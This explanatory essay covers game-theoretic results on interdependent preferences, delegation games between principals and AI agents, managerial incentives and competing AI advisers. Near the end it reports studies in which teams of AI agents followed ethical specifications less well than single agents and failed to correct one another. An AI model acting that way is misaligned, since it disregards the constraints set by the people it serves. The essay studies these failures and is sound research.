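If each instead loses half of the other's happiness, both get 2 when they choose 3. If Ana then chose 0, she would get −2 and Ben would get 4. She would like him to be miserable, but she can change only her own evening, and spoiling it would please him. If both chose 0, each would get 0. The equilibrium is therefore Pareto-optimal despite the hatred.

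The theorem restricts how players' payoffs can feed back on one another. For every combination of actions, exactly one set of payoffs must fit all the players' formulas, and happiness or misery must not grow without limit through this feedback. Both conditions must also hold among the remaining players when the payoffs of some are fixed. A small change in others' payoffs must not make a player's own payoff jump.

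The proof is easiest to follow when players like each other. Suppose an equilibrium is not Pareto-optimal, so some other set of actions would make someone better off and nobody worse off.

1. Let everyone switch to those actions, but for now calculate each player's payoff as if the others still had their equilibrium payoffs. Nobody comes out ahead, because anyone who did could have gained by switching alone.
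2. Put these equal or lower payoffs back into the formulas. Since the players like each other, the results can only stay the same or fall further. They eventually settle at a set of payoffs no higher than in equilibrium.
3. But the same actions were supposed to produce payoffs that are higher for someone and lower for no one. Two different sets of payoffs would then fit the same actions, which the conditions rule out.

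The argument is longer when players hate each other or have mixed feelings. Ray and Vohra also show that when all the players like each other, one set of payoffs is at least as good for everyone as any other, and every equilibrium gives those payoffs. The players have the same favourite outcome, as in the stag hunt, but here they can't get stuck at a worse one.

### Why High-Low doesn't qualify

High-Low has a Pareto-inferior equilibrium, so it must break one of the conditions. To see which, we can try to write Ana's payoff in terms of Ben's. If she plays High, she gets 2 when he gets 2 and 0 when he gets 0, and the same is true of Ben. If both play High, payoffs of 2 each fit these formulas, but so do payoffs of 0 each, with Ana unhappy because Ben is and Ben unhappy because Ana is. The formulas therefore don't determine the players' payoffs, although the original table does.

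Most games can be rewritten so that players seem to affect each other only through payoffs, but Ray and Vohra proved that if the original game has an equilibrium that isn't Pareto-optimal, the rewritten version must break at least one condition. Their formulas for the prisoner's dilemma determine a single set of payoffs for each pair of actions, but they contain jumps.

Very strong feelings can also break the conditions when players really do affect each other only through payoffs. In an example that Ray and Vohra credit to the economist Ted Bergstrom, two feuding neighbours each enjoy whiskey but lose twice the other's happiness. With *x* as the amount a neighbour drinks, from 0 to 1, the formulas imply a happiness of

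−⅓ × (own *x*) + ⅔ × (other's *x*).

Both therefore abstain and get 0, although each would get 1/3 if both drank as much as possible. Without limits on the feedback, the solution strangely implies that drinking makes a whiskey lover less happy.

Ray and Vohra's limits are sometimes stricter than necessary. *Games of Love and Hate* doesn't cover a player who responds more than one for one to the other's payoff without limit. But *Affective interdependence and welfare* (2023) shows that, in a class of two-player games where each player's payoff is the sum of their own enjoyment and their concern for the other, the equilibrium is still Pareto-optimal if the product of the two concern coefficients is below 1. For example, Ana could gain two units of happiness for each unit Ben has, as long as he gained less than half a unit for each of hers.

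Ray and Vohra don't claim that their games are common, but one of their examples shows that the theorem can apply to firms, which have no feelings. The example is based on a model of industrialisation by Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny. Each firm can build a factory, and its profit becomes part of national income, which people spend equally on all the firms' goods. Firms therefore affect each other only through their profits. One might expect a coordination failure in which no firm builds because the others aren't building.

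Suppose there are ten goods, wages total 100, and a factory halves the labour needed for each unit but has a fixed cost. If the fixed cost is 4, a firm makes a profit of about 1.05 if it builds alone and 2 if all ten build, so every firm builds without waiting for the others. If the fixed cost is 6, a firm loses about 1.05 if it builds alone and 2 if all ten build, so none should build. A factory helps the other firms only if it makes a profit, and in that case its owner already wants to build it. If a factory that lost money could still increase demand for the other firms' goods, for instance by paying higher wages, the firms could again get stuck with no factories even though all of them would profit from building together.

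## Faithful agents and badly served principals in delegation games

The firms, donors and drivers discussed so far all acted for themselves, so any loss of welfare fell on the players whose choices caused it. In a delegation game, agents make all the moves, and those moves determine the payoffs of the principals they act for. Sourbut and colleagues study the simplest version, in which each principal has exactly one agent. Agents also have payoffs of their own, and the welfare of either group is its average payoff.

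Their example has two self-driving cars with one passenger each. Route A is a motorway and route B runs along the beach. Each car's own objective, which reflects speed and comfort, assigns a value of 6 to A and 2 to B. If both cars take the same route, congestion lowers the value for each car by 3 on A or 2 on B. Passenger 1 likes the beach, and passenger 2 likes an empty motorway.

| Route of car 1, route of car 2 | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs |
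|---|---|---|
| A, A | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| A, B | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| B, A | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| B, B | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car does better on A whatever the other does, so both take it. The cars then average 3, although they would average 4 if they took different routes. Their passengers average 2.5, half what they would average if car 1 took the beach route and car 2 the motorway. Both passengers like that outcome best, so the cars are competing for a road that passenger 1 has no reason to want.

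Car 1 isn't pursuing what its passenger wants, which Sourbut and colleagues call a problem of control. The cars also fail to share the roads, which is a problem of cooperation. Either problem can come from poor alignment (the players want different things) or poor capability (they are bad at getting what they want), so there are four quantities to measure.

### Four measures

To compare players' preferences, we standardise their payoffs to a common scale. For each player, we subtract their average payoff over all outcomes from each payoff, then divide the results by the square root of the sum of their squares. Two players have the same standardised payoffs exactly when they rank all gambles in the same way. The distance between two players is the square root of the sum of squared differences between their standardised payoffs.

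The individual alignment of an agent with its own principal is

IA = 1 − ½ × (distance between agent and principal).

It is 1 if their preferences are identical and 0 if they are opposite. Car 2 scores 0.90 and car 1 only 0.24.

Individual capability is the share of the payoff within an agent's reach that it actually gets, given what the others do:

IC = (actual payoff − lowest available) / (highest available − lowest available).

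Capability uses the same fraction as Vanessa Kosoy's score, but applies it to the agent's own payoff rather than the payoff one player gives another. A car that takes route A nine times out of ten has a capability of 0.9. The formula uses only the car's objective, so a perfectly capable car can take its passenger down the wrong road every time.

Collective alignment compares each player with the group. Let *m*ᵢ be the size by which we divided player *i*'s payoffs, and *M* the sum of these sizes. Adding up all the players' payoffs, after subtracting their averages, and dividing by *M* gives a standardised version of total welfare. Then

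CA = 1 − Σ (*m*ᵢ/*M*) × (distance between player *i* and total welfare).

Each car's payoffs average 2.75 over the four outcomes. Subtracting this average leaves car 1 with 0.25, 3.25, −0.75 and −2.75, whose size is 4.33. Car 2 has the same numbers with the middle two swapped, so the mean of the two cars is 0.25, 1.25, 1.25 and −2.75. Each car differs from that mean by 2 in two outcomes and matches it in the other two, so its distance from the mean is √8, or 2.83. Dividing by 4.33 gives 0.65, so the cars' collective alignment is about 0.35.

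A two-player zero-sum game scores 0 and the stag hunt scores 0.29, so the cars' score is close to that of the stag hunt. The passengers score 0.63, so their preferences are considerably more similar than those of their cars. When two players' payoffs vary equally, the score depends only on the correlation between their payoffs and rises with it.

Like the payoff correlation, this score depends partly on outcomes that nobody would choose. Adding a third route for car 1 that gave both cars −10 would raise the score to 0.82. Sourbut and colleagues deliberately count all outcomes. How well the agents play affects which outcomes are equilibria, so a score based only on equilibria would measure capability as well as alignment.

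Collective capability is what the agents achieve beyond the worst they might do separately. It uses three levels of the agents' average payoff: the best possible (*w*_best), the worst equilibrium (*w*_eq), and the worst result when each agent acts separately and makes errors of its usual size (*w*_err). Then

CC = (actual average − *w*_err) / (*w*_best − *w*_eq).

Like the price of anarchy, this measure uses the worst equilibrium as its reference point. If the cars make no errors, the formula reduces to their average minus 3, which is 0 when both take the motorway and 1 when they take turns on it. The measure doesn't depend on how the cars cooperate. A signal telling one car to take the beach route wouldn't be enough here, because that car would gain by ignoring it. The cars would need a way to hold each other to the arrangement.

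A car that gives up the motorway isn't choosing its best response, so one trip can't show both capabilities at their highest. We have to judge individual capability by how agents act when each is on its own, and collective capability by what they achieve together. Estimating either from data is a further problem.

Sourbut and colleagues proved that each of the four measures can take any value while the other three stay fixed. High-Low shows why a high score on three of them isn't enough. If two faithful agents are at Low-Low, their individual alignment, individual capability and collective alignment are all 1. Their collective capability is 0.25. (It isn't 0, because the equilibrium in which both randomise is even worse.)

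Cooperation between the cars doesn't make up for car 1's poor alignment either. Suppose each car picks its route at random, with fixed probabilities that give the cars an average payoff of at least 3.5. The passengers then average between 3.75 and 5 if car 2 usually gets the motorway, but between 2.75 and 3 if car 1 usually does. The cars' average payoff is the same in both cases, but in the second the wrong passenger is usually on the motorway.

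### Nobody disobeys and nobody blunders

Faithful and capable agents can still have a single equilibrium that is terrible for their principals. Sourbut and colleagues prove this with a prisoner's dilemma, which can be pictured as two cars meeting where the road narrows. Each car can give way or push ahead. If both give way, each gets 0.99. If both push, each gets 0.01. If only one pushes, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. Each passenger has the same payoffs as their car.

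Pushing is better for each car whatever the other does, so the passengers end up with 0.01 each. They lose 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though both cars want exactly what their passengers want and neither makes a mistake. Moving the 0.99 payoff closer to 1 and the 0.01 payoff closer to 0 brings the loss arbitrarily close to 1.

This game has a collective alignment of only 0.29, but a second construction, a variant of the traveller's dilemma, shows that the problem can persist even when preferences are closer. Suppose each car has 99 driving styles, from 1 (most considerate) to 99 (pushiest). If both use style *j*, each gets 1 − *j*/100. If one car then moves up a single style, it gains 0.01 and the other loses 0.02. If the styles are more than one apart, the cars block each other and both get 0.

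At style 1 both cars get 0.99, but each could get 1 by switching to style 2. Once both have switched, each gets 0.98 and could get 0.99 by switching to style 3. The same incentive exists at every step until both reach style 99, where each gets 0.01. Randomising doesn't produce another equilibrium, because a car always does better by replacing the most considerate style in use with a pushier one. Style 99 for both is therefore the only equilibrium.

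| Number of styles | Collective alignment | Best average payoff | Payoff in the only equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

With 99 styles, the cars' payoffs never differ by more than 0.03, so their preferences over the whole table are almost the same. But a car deciding whether to switch compares two neighbouring styles, where the relevant difference is only 0.01. Adding more styles makes the steps smaller, which brings the cars' preferences closer together, but it also makes the staircase longer, so the loss of welfare rises along with collective alignment.

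How worrying this is depends on whether agents would keep undercutting each other down to the lowest number, which people often don't do. The size of the bonus for naming the lower number doesn't change the equilibrium in the original traveller's dilemma, but *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* (2022) cites experiments in which play moved towards the highest number when the bonus was small and towards the lowest when it was large. *Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler's Dilemma* (2022) offers a possible explanation. Neighbouring numbers form a prisoner's dilemma, but the choice between high and low numbers as a whole resembles a coordination game in which both players do better with high numbers. Players can stay near the top if they compare these ranges, but not if they look only one step ahead.

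The small-bonus case is the one that resembles the construction with 99 styles, so I expect human drivers to do much better than its equilibrium. Agents may not do as well if they are better than people at finding small gains. An agent trained to take every available improvement has a higher individual capability on this measure, and here taking those improvements leads it down to style 99.

### Small errors that add up

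Sourbut and colleagues also show that slightly incompetent players can do very badly in a game where perfect players would do as well as possible. Suppose two cars pass each other on a narrow road. Drifting towards the middle reduces a car's own payoff by 1% and the other car's by 99%. If both keep to their lanes, each gets 1, which is the best possible result and an equilibrium. If both drift, each gets 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099.

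A drifting car could raise its own payoff only to 0.01 by correcting its course. If it could also have stopped and got nothing, it is getting 99% of the payoff it could get, so its individual capability is 0.99. Two cars that are each 99% capable can therefore lose more than 99% of their payoffs. Individual capability stays high because it reflects only how much a car's error reduces that car's own payoff.

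In many games, agents' errors do less harm. On the motorway and the beach road, each car can take the wrong route up to 40% of the time without bringing the cars' average below 3. If each car independently and mistakenly takes the beach route one time in five, their average even rises to 3.2, because they get in each other's way less often.

### Whose payoff counts for more

Faithful agents who cooperate perfectly can still choose an outcome with lower total welfare for their principals. Suppose the agents must agree on one of two outcomes, and agent 2 counts its principal's payoff tenfold.

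| Outcome | Principals' payoffs | Principals' total | Agents' payoffs | Agents' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9, 1 | 10 | 9, 10 | 19 |
| Y | 4, 3 | 7 | 4, 30 | 34 |

Multiplying by ten leaves agent 2's preferences identical to its principal's, so both agents have an individual alignment of 1. But agents who maximise their own total choose Y, while the principals' total is higher at X. Sourbut and colleagues call the missing ingredient calibration. The agents are perfectly calibrated if the ratio

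*r*ᵢ = (size of principal *i*'s payoffs) / (size of agent *i*'s payoffs)

is the same for every pair. Here the ratios are 1 and 1/10. Calibration needn't be perfect in this case, since the agents would choose X as long as agent 2 multiplied its principal's payoffs by less than 2.5.

Adding up the payoffs of machines makes sense even if they have no wellbeing to compare, because the sizes of the payoffs describe how the agents settle trade-offs. If two agents cooperate but regularly resolve disputes in favour of principal 2, they act as if that principal's payoffs counted for more. Sourbut and colleagues suggest that such a weighting could come from the principals' instructions or from the rates at which goods exchange, neither of which has to be fair.

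Perfect individual alignment and maximum capability of both kinds guarantee the principals a Pareto-optimal outcome. Y is Pareto-optimal because moving to X would hurt principal 2. Guaranteeing the highest total also requires calibration, unless all the agents have identical preferences, because then every weighting favours the same outcome.

### How much the principals can lose

The main theorem combines these problems into an upper limit on the principals' loss, meaning the gap between their best possible average payoff and the one they get. With *n* principals, and *p*ᵢ for the size of principal *i*'s payoffs, the loss is at most

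(4*K*/*n*) × Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + *r*\* × [(*w*_eq − *w*_err) + (1 − CC)(*w*_best − *w*_eq)] + *R*.

The first term is the harm from agents who want something other than what their principals want, and it is larger for principals with more at stake. The constant *K* converts a distance between preferences into the largest possible difference in a single outcome. The square brackets contain the damage from individual errors, followed by the damage from failing to cooperate. The factor *r*\*, which lies between the smallest and largest calibration ratios, converts the agents' losses into the principals' units. *R* is the remainder due to poor calibration. It is zero if all the ratios are equal or, with a suitable choice of *r*\*, if the agents' collective alignment is 1.

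If the passengers had the same payoffs as their cars, every term would be 0 except the one for cooperation, which would be 4 − 3 = 1. They would lose exactly that much when both cars take the motorway. With the passengers' real tastes, the limit is about 3.9 even with the smallest valid *K*. The passengers actually lose 2.5 and could not lose more than 3.5 in any outcome, so the theorem does not rule out any outcome.

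The cooperation term's link to welfare also holds partly by definition, because collective capability is defined by the welfare the agents achieve. The theorem's contribution is to show how the agents' losses carry over to their principals, and that alignment, capability and calibration together account for every source of loss.

Collective alignment has a separate limit of its own. Let the ideal be the average payoff if every player could have their favourite outcome at once. Then

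ideal − *w*_best ≤ (*K*/*n*) × *M* × (1 − CA).

For the cars, the ideal is 6 and the best possible average is 4. The gap of 2 is within the limit of about 2.4. The same formula applies to the principals' payoffs.

This inequality explains how players with nearly identical preferences can do so badly. High collective alignment means that some available outcome comes close to giving everyone what they most want, but it doesn't limit how far the players fall short of that outcome. With 99 driving styles, the best available outcome is 0.01 below everyone's ideal, and the outcome the players reach is another 0.98 below that.

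### Random games are kinder

Sourbut and colleagues simulated games that were not designed to produce bad outcomes. They drew the principals' payoffs at random, adjusted them to reach a chosen level of collective alignment, and then generated agents with a chosen level of individual alignment. For each game, they averaged the principals' welfare over the outcomes consistent with the agents' capabilities, including only outcomes in which no player randomises.

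The main experiment used games with about ten outcomes. Three of the measures stayed at 0.9 while the fourth varied, with 25 random games at each step. The principals' average welfare rose with each measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which Sourbut and colleagues attribute to the ease of coordinating in small games. The pattern held in games with about 100 and 1,000 outcomes and when the other measures were fixed at levels from 0 to 1. However, the theoretical limits were looser in larger games and at lower levels.

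These averages are consistent with the staircase of driving styles, because a table of random payoffs is unlikely to contain 98 temptations in a row, each leading to the next. But real games aren't random, and competition between similar products or services can produce such a series of small temptations. The simulations therefore suggest that greater collective alignment will probably help when little is known about the game, but they don't guarantee that it will help in a particular one. The result for collective capability is weaker evidence, because raising that measure removed the agents' worst outcomes before the averaging.

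Another 100,000 simulated games tested calibration with four players. In some versions all the players' ratios were equal, and in others one player's ratio was 1.4, 2 or 5 times the others'. When the ratios differed, principals could lose welfare even if their agents were perfectly aligned with them and achieved the highest possible total welfare for the agents themselves.

### Comparing payoffs and stepping in

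Collective alignment and calibration depend on the units of payoff, just as total welfare does. For example, tripling passenger 1's payoffs lowers the passengers' collective alignment from 0.63 to 0.50 and changes the calibration ratios. In the choice between X and Y, if principal 2's payoffs deserved ten times the weight, agent 2 would be perfectly calibrated and Y would be the right choice. Someone who cared most about the worse-off principal would prefer Y anyway, since it gives that principal 3 instead of 1. Such rescaling doesn't change individual alignment or the guarantee of a Pareto-optimal outcome, so they are the safest parts of the theory to use when there is no common unit.

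The model also assumes that principals never act, but real passengers can often overrule their cars. Doing so can correct an unfaithful agent. If passenger 1 insisted on the beach route while car 2 stayed on the motorway, the passengers' average would double from 2.5 to 5. But overruling doesn't remove a bad equilibrium between faithful agents. Where the road narrows, a selfish passenger who took the wheel would push ahead just as the car did.

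Principals can also influence agents through pay. *Contracts with Cooperating Principals* (2026) studies several principals who share one agent. The agent chooses a separate action for each principal, and they pay it according to the results. Principals who cooperate can always ignore each other's results and deal with the agent separately, so cooperating can't reduce what they get in total. The faithful cars have no such fallback, because each car's route affects the other's passenger whether or not they cooperate.

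### One agent for each person

The choice to give each principal a separate agent can create the cooperation problem. A single dispatcher for both cars could send them on different routes. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared these arrangements using language models in *Worse Together*. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers each had jobs to run on a shared computing budget that was too small to run them all. Either one coordinator served everyone, or each researcher had their own agent. The score was the value of the finished work as a percentage of the best possible value.

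| Model | One coordinator | Separate agents that can talk | Separate agents that can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64 | 30 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

The users' interests did conflict, but much of the trouble seems to come from a lack of capability. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Adding a leader with no jobs of its own improved results at every team size, and leaders told to rank jobs by value outperformed the coordinator in groups of four and eight.

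In another setting, agents arranged a shared meal or trip, and one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the final order, but that agent had often not received it before committing. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts with Opus 5. Agents with the same goals honoured the request in 73% of reruns when the order was blocked until the ordering agent had read its messages, compared with 46% without the block.

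A coordinator isn't always better than separate agents. In a simulated clinic, each caller's agent had to find an urgent appointment and rebook whoever had that slot. Separate Opus 5 agents succeeded 71% of the time and the coordinator 84%, but clearer booking instructions raised the separate agents to 95%. A coordinator also has to decide how much each user's request matters, so a single agent still faces the calibration problem.

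In the opposite arrangement, where many agents serve one principal, a principal who checks each agent separately could overestimate how faithfully the team will act. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 business tasks to simulated consultancies and software teams. Both achieved the business goals better than single agents did but followed their ethical specifications less well. Agents working on a narrow part of a task lost sight of constraints that applied to the whole, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others.

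## Agents who want something different and serve their principals well

A principal can do better with an agent whose preferences differ from its own, because other players respond to what they expect the agent to do. Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. Each firm's owner, the principal, wants only profit and hires a manager, the agent, to decide how much to produce.

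If the managers also want only profit, each one's best output is half the difference between 12 and the rival's output. Both produce 4, the price is 4 and each owner earns 16.

Suppose owner 1 publicly commits to a contract that makes its manager maximise profit plus 3 for every unit produced. (The owner can lower the manager's base salary so that total pay stays the same.) This manager produces 1.5 units more than before for any output of the rival. The rival's manager expects this and produces less. In equilibrium the firms produce 6 and 3, the price is 3, and the owners earn 18 and 9. The bonus raises owner 1's profit even though it lowers the manager's individual alignment with owner 1.

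Owner 2 can do the same. An owner's most profitable bonus is 3 minus a quarter of the other owner's bonus, so if both choose freely, they settle on 2.4 each. The table shows what the owners earn with and without that bonus.

| | Owner 2: no bonus | Owner 2: bonus of 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner 1: no bonus | 16, 16 | 10.24, 17.92 |
| Owner 1: bonus of 2.4 | 17.92, 10.24 | 11.52, 11.52 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma between the owners, who each earn 11.52 instead of 16. Customers benefit because the price falls from 4 to 2.4. Managers who cared equally about both firms' profits would each produce 3 and earn 18 for their owner, but each owner would want only the other to hire such a manager.

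The economist John Vickers analysed contracts of this kind in 1985. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, studied managers paid on a mixture of profit and sales revenue. Rewarding revenue makes a manager act as if production cost less than it does, so it has no effect when production is free. But if each unit costs 3 and the price is 15 minus total output, the profits are the same as in the example above. An owner facing a profit-seeking rival would then reward revenue alone, and two owners who both chose their contracts would each give profit a weight of one fifth.

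Fanti, Gori and Sodini (2017) found that the dilemma can disappear if managers bargain with owners over their contracts. Whether owners then return to rewarding profit alone depends on the degree of bargaining and on how different the firms' products are.

### Why the rival has to know

The bonus pays off only because it makes the other manager produce less. If that manager doesn't know about it and still produces 4, the manager with a bonus of 3 produces 5.5. The price falls to 2.5 and owner 1 earns 13.75, less than the 16 it would have earned without the bonus.

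Owner 1 also has a motive to cheat. Once the rival has chosen 3 units, firm 1 would earn the most by producing 4.5, for a profit of 20.25 instead of 18. The owner could therefore announce the bonus and privately tell the manager to ignore it. A rival who suspected this would have no reason to cut back to 3.

Fershtman and Judd reply that firms rarely change their managers' contracts, that managers learn each other's incentives through repeated dealings, and that every owner wants rivals to know its manager's incentives. So rivals plausibly know the official contract, but an owner and manager could still have a private understanding. Managers compete only once in their model, so it assumes the result of this learning rather than deriving it.

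Fershtman and Judd assume that owners write contracts before they know how strong demand will be, while managers choose output afterwards. This gives owner 1 a reason to leave the decision to its manager and influence it through pay, rather than order the manager to produce 6. If both owners could fix output by giving orders, they would be playing the original game themselves, and each would produce 4.

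### When managers set prices

When firms compete on price, owners want to distort their managers' preferences in the opposite direction. Suppose the two products differ somewhat, and each firm sells 12 minus twice its own price, plus the other's price, again at no cost. Profit-seeking managers each charge 4, and each firm earns 32. A manager eager to sell would cut the price, and the rival would respond by cutting its own.

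Owner 1 does better with a manager who is slightly reluctant to sell. Under the best such contract, the manager charges about 4.29, and the rival then raises its price to 4.07. Owner 1 earns 32.1 and owner 2 earns 33.2, so the rival gains more than the owner who committed to the contract. If both owners choose such contracts, both prices rise to about 4.36 and each owner earns 33.3. The distorted incentives now help both owners, while customers pay more. Consistent with this, Fershtman and Judd found that owners who compete on price pay their managers to keep sales low.

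### Players who want to come out ahead

An agent might also care about beating the other player. *The Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences* (Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi, 1999) compares players who want only their own material payoff with players who also care about their relative payoff, which is their own payoff divided by the group's average. All players have the same options and the same material payoffs. In many games, the players who care only about their material payoff earn less of it than the players who also care about relative payoff.

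With two players, this happens when a higher action by one makes a higher action more attractive to the other, as with prices. To prove this, suppose that Ana cares only about money, while Ben also wants to earn more than she does. Suppose too that in equilibrium Ana chooses *a*, Ben chooses *b*, and Ana earns more.

1. Ana's choice is a best response, so *a* earns at least as much against *b* as *b* does.
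2. Since the players' actions reinforce each other, *a* must do strictly better than *b* against *a*.
3. Ben could therefore copy Ana. He would earn more money and would no longer be behind, so he can't have been in equilibrium.

In some games, as when firms choose quantities, one player's higher action makes a higher action less attractive to the other. The competitive player still earns more in these games under further conditions, including that the original game has only one equilibrium and that raising one's own action always hurts or always helps the other player. Koçkesen and colleagues prove similar results for larger groups and report that standard models of arms races, shared resources and public goods meet their conditions.

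These theorems compare two players in the same game, and they don't show that a player earns more by caring about relative payoffs. In the pricing example, suppose firm 2 cares enough about its share of total profit to charge 3.60. Firm 1 responds with 3.90, and the firms earn 30.4 and 31.3. Firm 2 earns more than its rival, but it would have earned 32 if it had cared only about profit, so its owner would not want such a manager. When firms choose quantities instead of prices, Koçkesen and colleagues prove that an owner facing a profit-seeking firm always gains by giving its manager some concern for relative profit, as long as the rival can see the contract.

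A player who wants to win can also finish behind her opponent when a game has several equilibria. In one example, two players can each be aggressive or mild. Each gets 10 if both are mild and 1 if both are aggressive. If only one is aggressive, that player gets 15 and the other gets 5. A competitive player can end up as the mild one. Becoming aggressive too would bring her level with her opponent but reduce her own payoff from 5 to 1, and a moderately competitive player would not accept that loss.

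The comparison within a game matters most where success determines who survives. If higher-earning preferences spread through a small population in which everyone plays everyone, people who want only money can't drive out a single competitive newcomer in the games these theorems cover. Everyone could then become poorer as the competitive preferences spread, just as both firms became poorer in the pricing example.

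### Telling representatives to dread a harmless outcome

Owners who choose bonuses separately can hurt each other. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) considers principals who change their agents' preferences together, in a way that can't leave any principal worse off than if each had told its agent to do its best.

In one example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand or yield the desert and whether to send an army. If only one country sends an army, it gets a payoff of 5 and the other gets −5. The table gives the payoffs when both countries send armies and when neither does.

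| Country 1, country 2 | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs without armies | Altered payoffs given to the representatives, without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, Demand | −5, −5 | 1, 1 | −5, −5 |
| Demand, Yield | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Yield, Demand | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Yield, Yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Sending an army but yielding is better than either unarmed option whatever the other country does, so representatives who do their best will both send armies. They may then both demand the desert and go to war. The countries trust their representatives' judgement but can't predict what they will choose, so they don't know how likely war is.

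The countries can instead tell both representatives to leave the armies at home and to treat two unarmed demands as if they were as bad as war. The representatives then face the same payoffs as they did with armies. If they play the two games in the same way, they will both demand the desert whenever they would have gone to war, but each country will get 1 instead of −5. In every other case the countries get what they would have got anyway. Each country can therefore see that it can't lose, even without knowing how likely war was. If the chance of war was 10%, each gains 0.6 on average.

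The representatives' preferences have to differ from the countries' true payoffs. If the representatives used the true payoffs for the game without armies, each would do better by demanding, whatever the other did, and each country would get 1 for certain. That would be worse for a country whose representative would otherwise have won the desert and got 2. The countries also can't agree on one outcome in advance, because no outcome gives both of them at least as much as they might have got by default. High-Low is easier, since the principals could tell both agents to play High.

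Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about the representatives. The first is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options. The second is that removing an option that is always worse than another doesn't change what they do. Both assumptions seem mild, but the first could fail if the representatives are too loyal. A representative who secretly cared about the country's true payoffs would know that an unarmed clash is harmless and might demand the desert more often.

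The countries also need instructions that are visible, binding and conditional on each other. If one country disarmed unconditionally, the other could send an army and get 5. Each therefore instructs its representative to play the altered game only if the other country has given the matching instruction, and otherwise to send an army and demand the desert. A country that breaks the arrangement can then get at most 0. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such instructions form a Nash equilibrium if each principal would by default have got at least what it could secure against an opponent trying to hurt it. The representatives could be computer programs that read each other's code, or people bound by a contract that takes effect only when everyone has signed.

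Such arrangements can be hard to find. Deciding from the two assumptions alone whether a game has one is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly for every large game. The problem becomes much easier if the principals can create new options that lead to any payoffs they could otherwise have achieved. A game may also have several safe improvements, and the principals then still have to choose among them.

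### Advisers whose biases cancel out

In both cases, the principals choose their agents' preferences. People who ask an AI system for advice usually can't choose its preferences, and its provider may have its own agenda. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask when competition between such providers can give a user advice as good as a perfectly aligned adviser's.

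Suppose a doctor chooses between drug A, which is right for 60% of patients, and drug B, which is right for the rest. She can't tell which patients need which drug, but an AI adviser can. Her payoff is the share of patients who get the right drug. Each drug's maker runs an adviser and values that share too, but also gets 2 for each patient who takes its drug.

| Average per patient | Doctor | Maker of A | Maker of B |
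|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets drug A | 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Everyone gets the right drug | 1 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

If only the maker of A had an adviser, that adviser would recommend A to everyone, and the doctor would have no reason to disagree. But the maker of B could attract her with more accurate advice, which would also sell more of B. The maker of A could then win her back with even more accurate advice, and so on until she gets the best advice possible.

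It works because every prescription benefits exactly one maker. The average of the makers' payoffs is therefore the doctor's payoff plus 1, although neither maker wants what she wants. Collina and colleagues generalise this condition. Let *u* be the user's payoff and *U*₁, *U*₂ and so on the providers' payoffs, all on a scale from 0 to 1. There must be weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that

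*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *c*

is within ε of *u* for every action and every state of the world. Mathematicians would say that the user's payoff function lies close to the convex hull of the providers', apart from a constant. The user doesn't need to know the weights.

In the simplest version of the model, each provider commits to how its AI will converse, and the user picks the one that would help her most. Providers care about what she does even if she picks another adviser. In every Nash equilibrium among the providers, her expected payoff is at least what a perfectly aligned adviser would give her minus 2ε. The proof resembles the bidding for the doctor:

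1. Suppose the user gets less than this. Any provider could then switch to the perfectly aligned adviser's way of conversing, and she would choose that provider.
2. In equilibrium no provider gains by doing so. The weighted average of the providers' payoffs is therefore at least as high now as it would be after the switch.
3. But that average, plus the constant, is always within ε of the user's payoff. Her payoff now can't be more than 2ε below what it would be after the switch, which contradicts the assumption.

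Collina and colleagues prove similar guarantees for users who talk to every adviser, including users who don't always choose the best action. These guarantees require extra assumptions about what the user can learn from a conversation.

Advisers with opposite biases can still serve their principal badly if they ignore each other. In another example from the paper, a judge hears a prosecutor who wants convictions and a defence lawyer who wants acquittals. Two thirds of defendants are guilty, and the judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The lawyers' payoffs add up to hers, so the condition holds exactly. If each lawyer plans as though the other didn't exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict everyone anyway. The defence lawyer describes all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones as innocent, which is just credible enough for the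 judge to acquit them. The judge then averages 5/3 after listening to both lawyers. If the lawyers respond to each other, she gets 2 in every equilibrium.

### How often a good mixture exists

Collina and colleagues tested the condition on several sets of preferences. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 mini rated 1,000 moral scenarios under a prompt representing the user and 100 rephrasings representing imperfect advisers. The best weighted mixture of the advisers had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single adviser. In another experiment, average human film ratings represented the user and 100 differently prompted raters represented the advisers. The best mixture cut the error by about 75%, but a simple average did worse than the best single rater, so the improvement depended on the weights.

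Rephrasings of the user's own prompt are an easy test because they all aim at the same target. But the results were similar when prompts described quite different characters, such as a utilitarian, a legal analyst or a fan of action films. In survey data, mixtures of nine language models' answers also matched individual Americans' opinions better than the best single model did.

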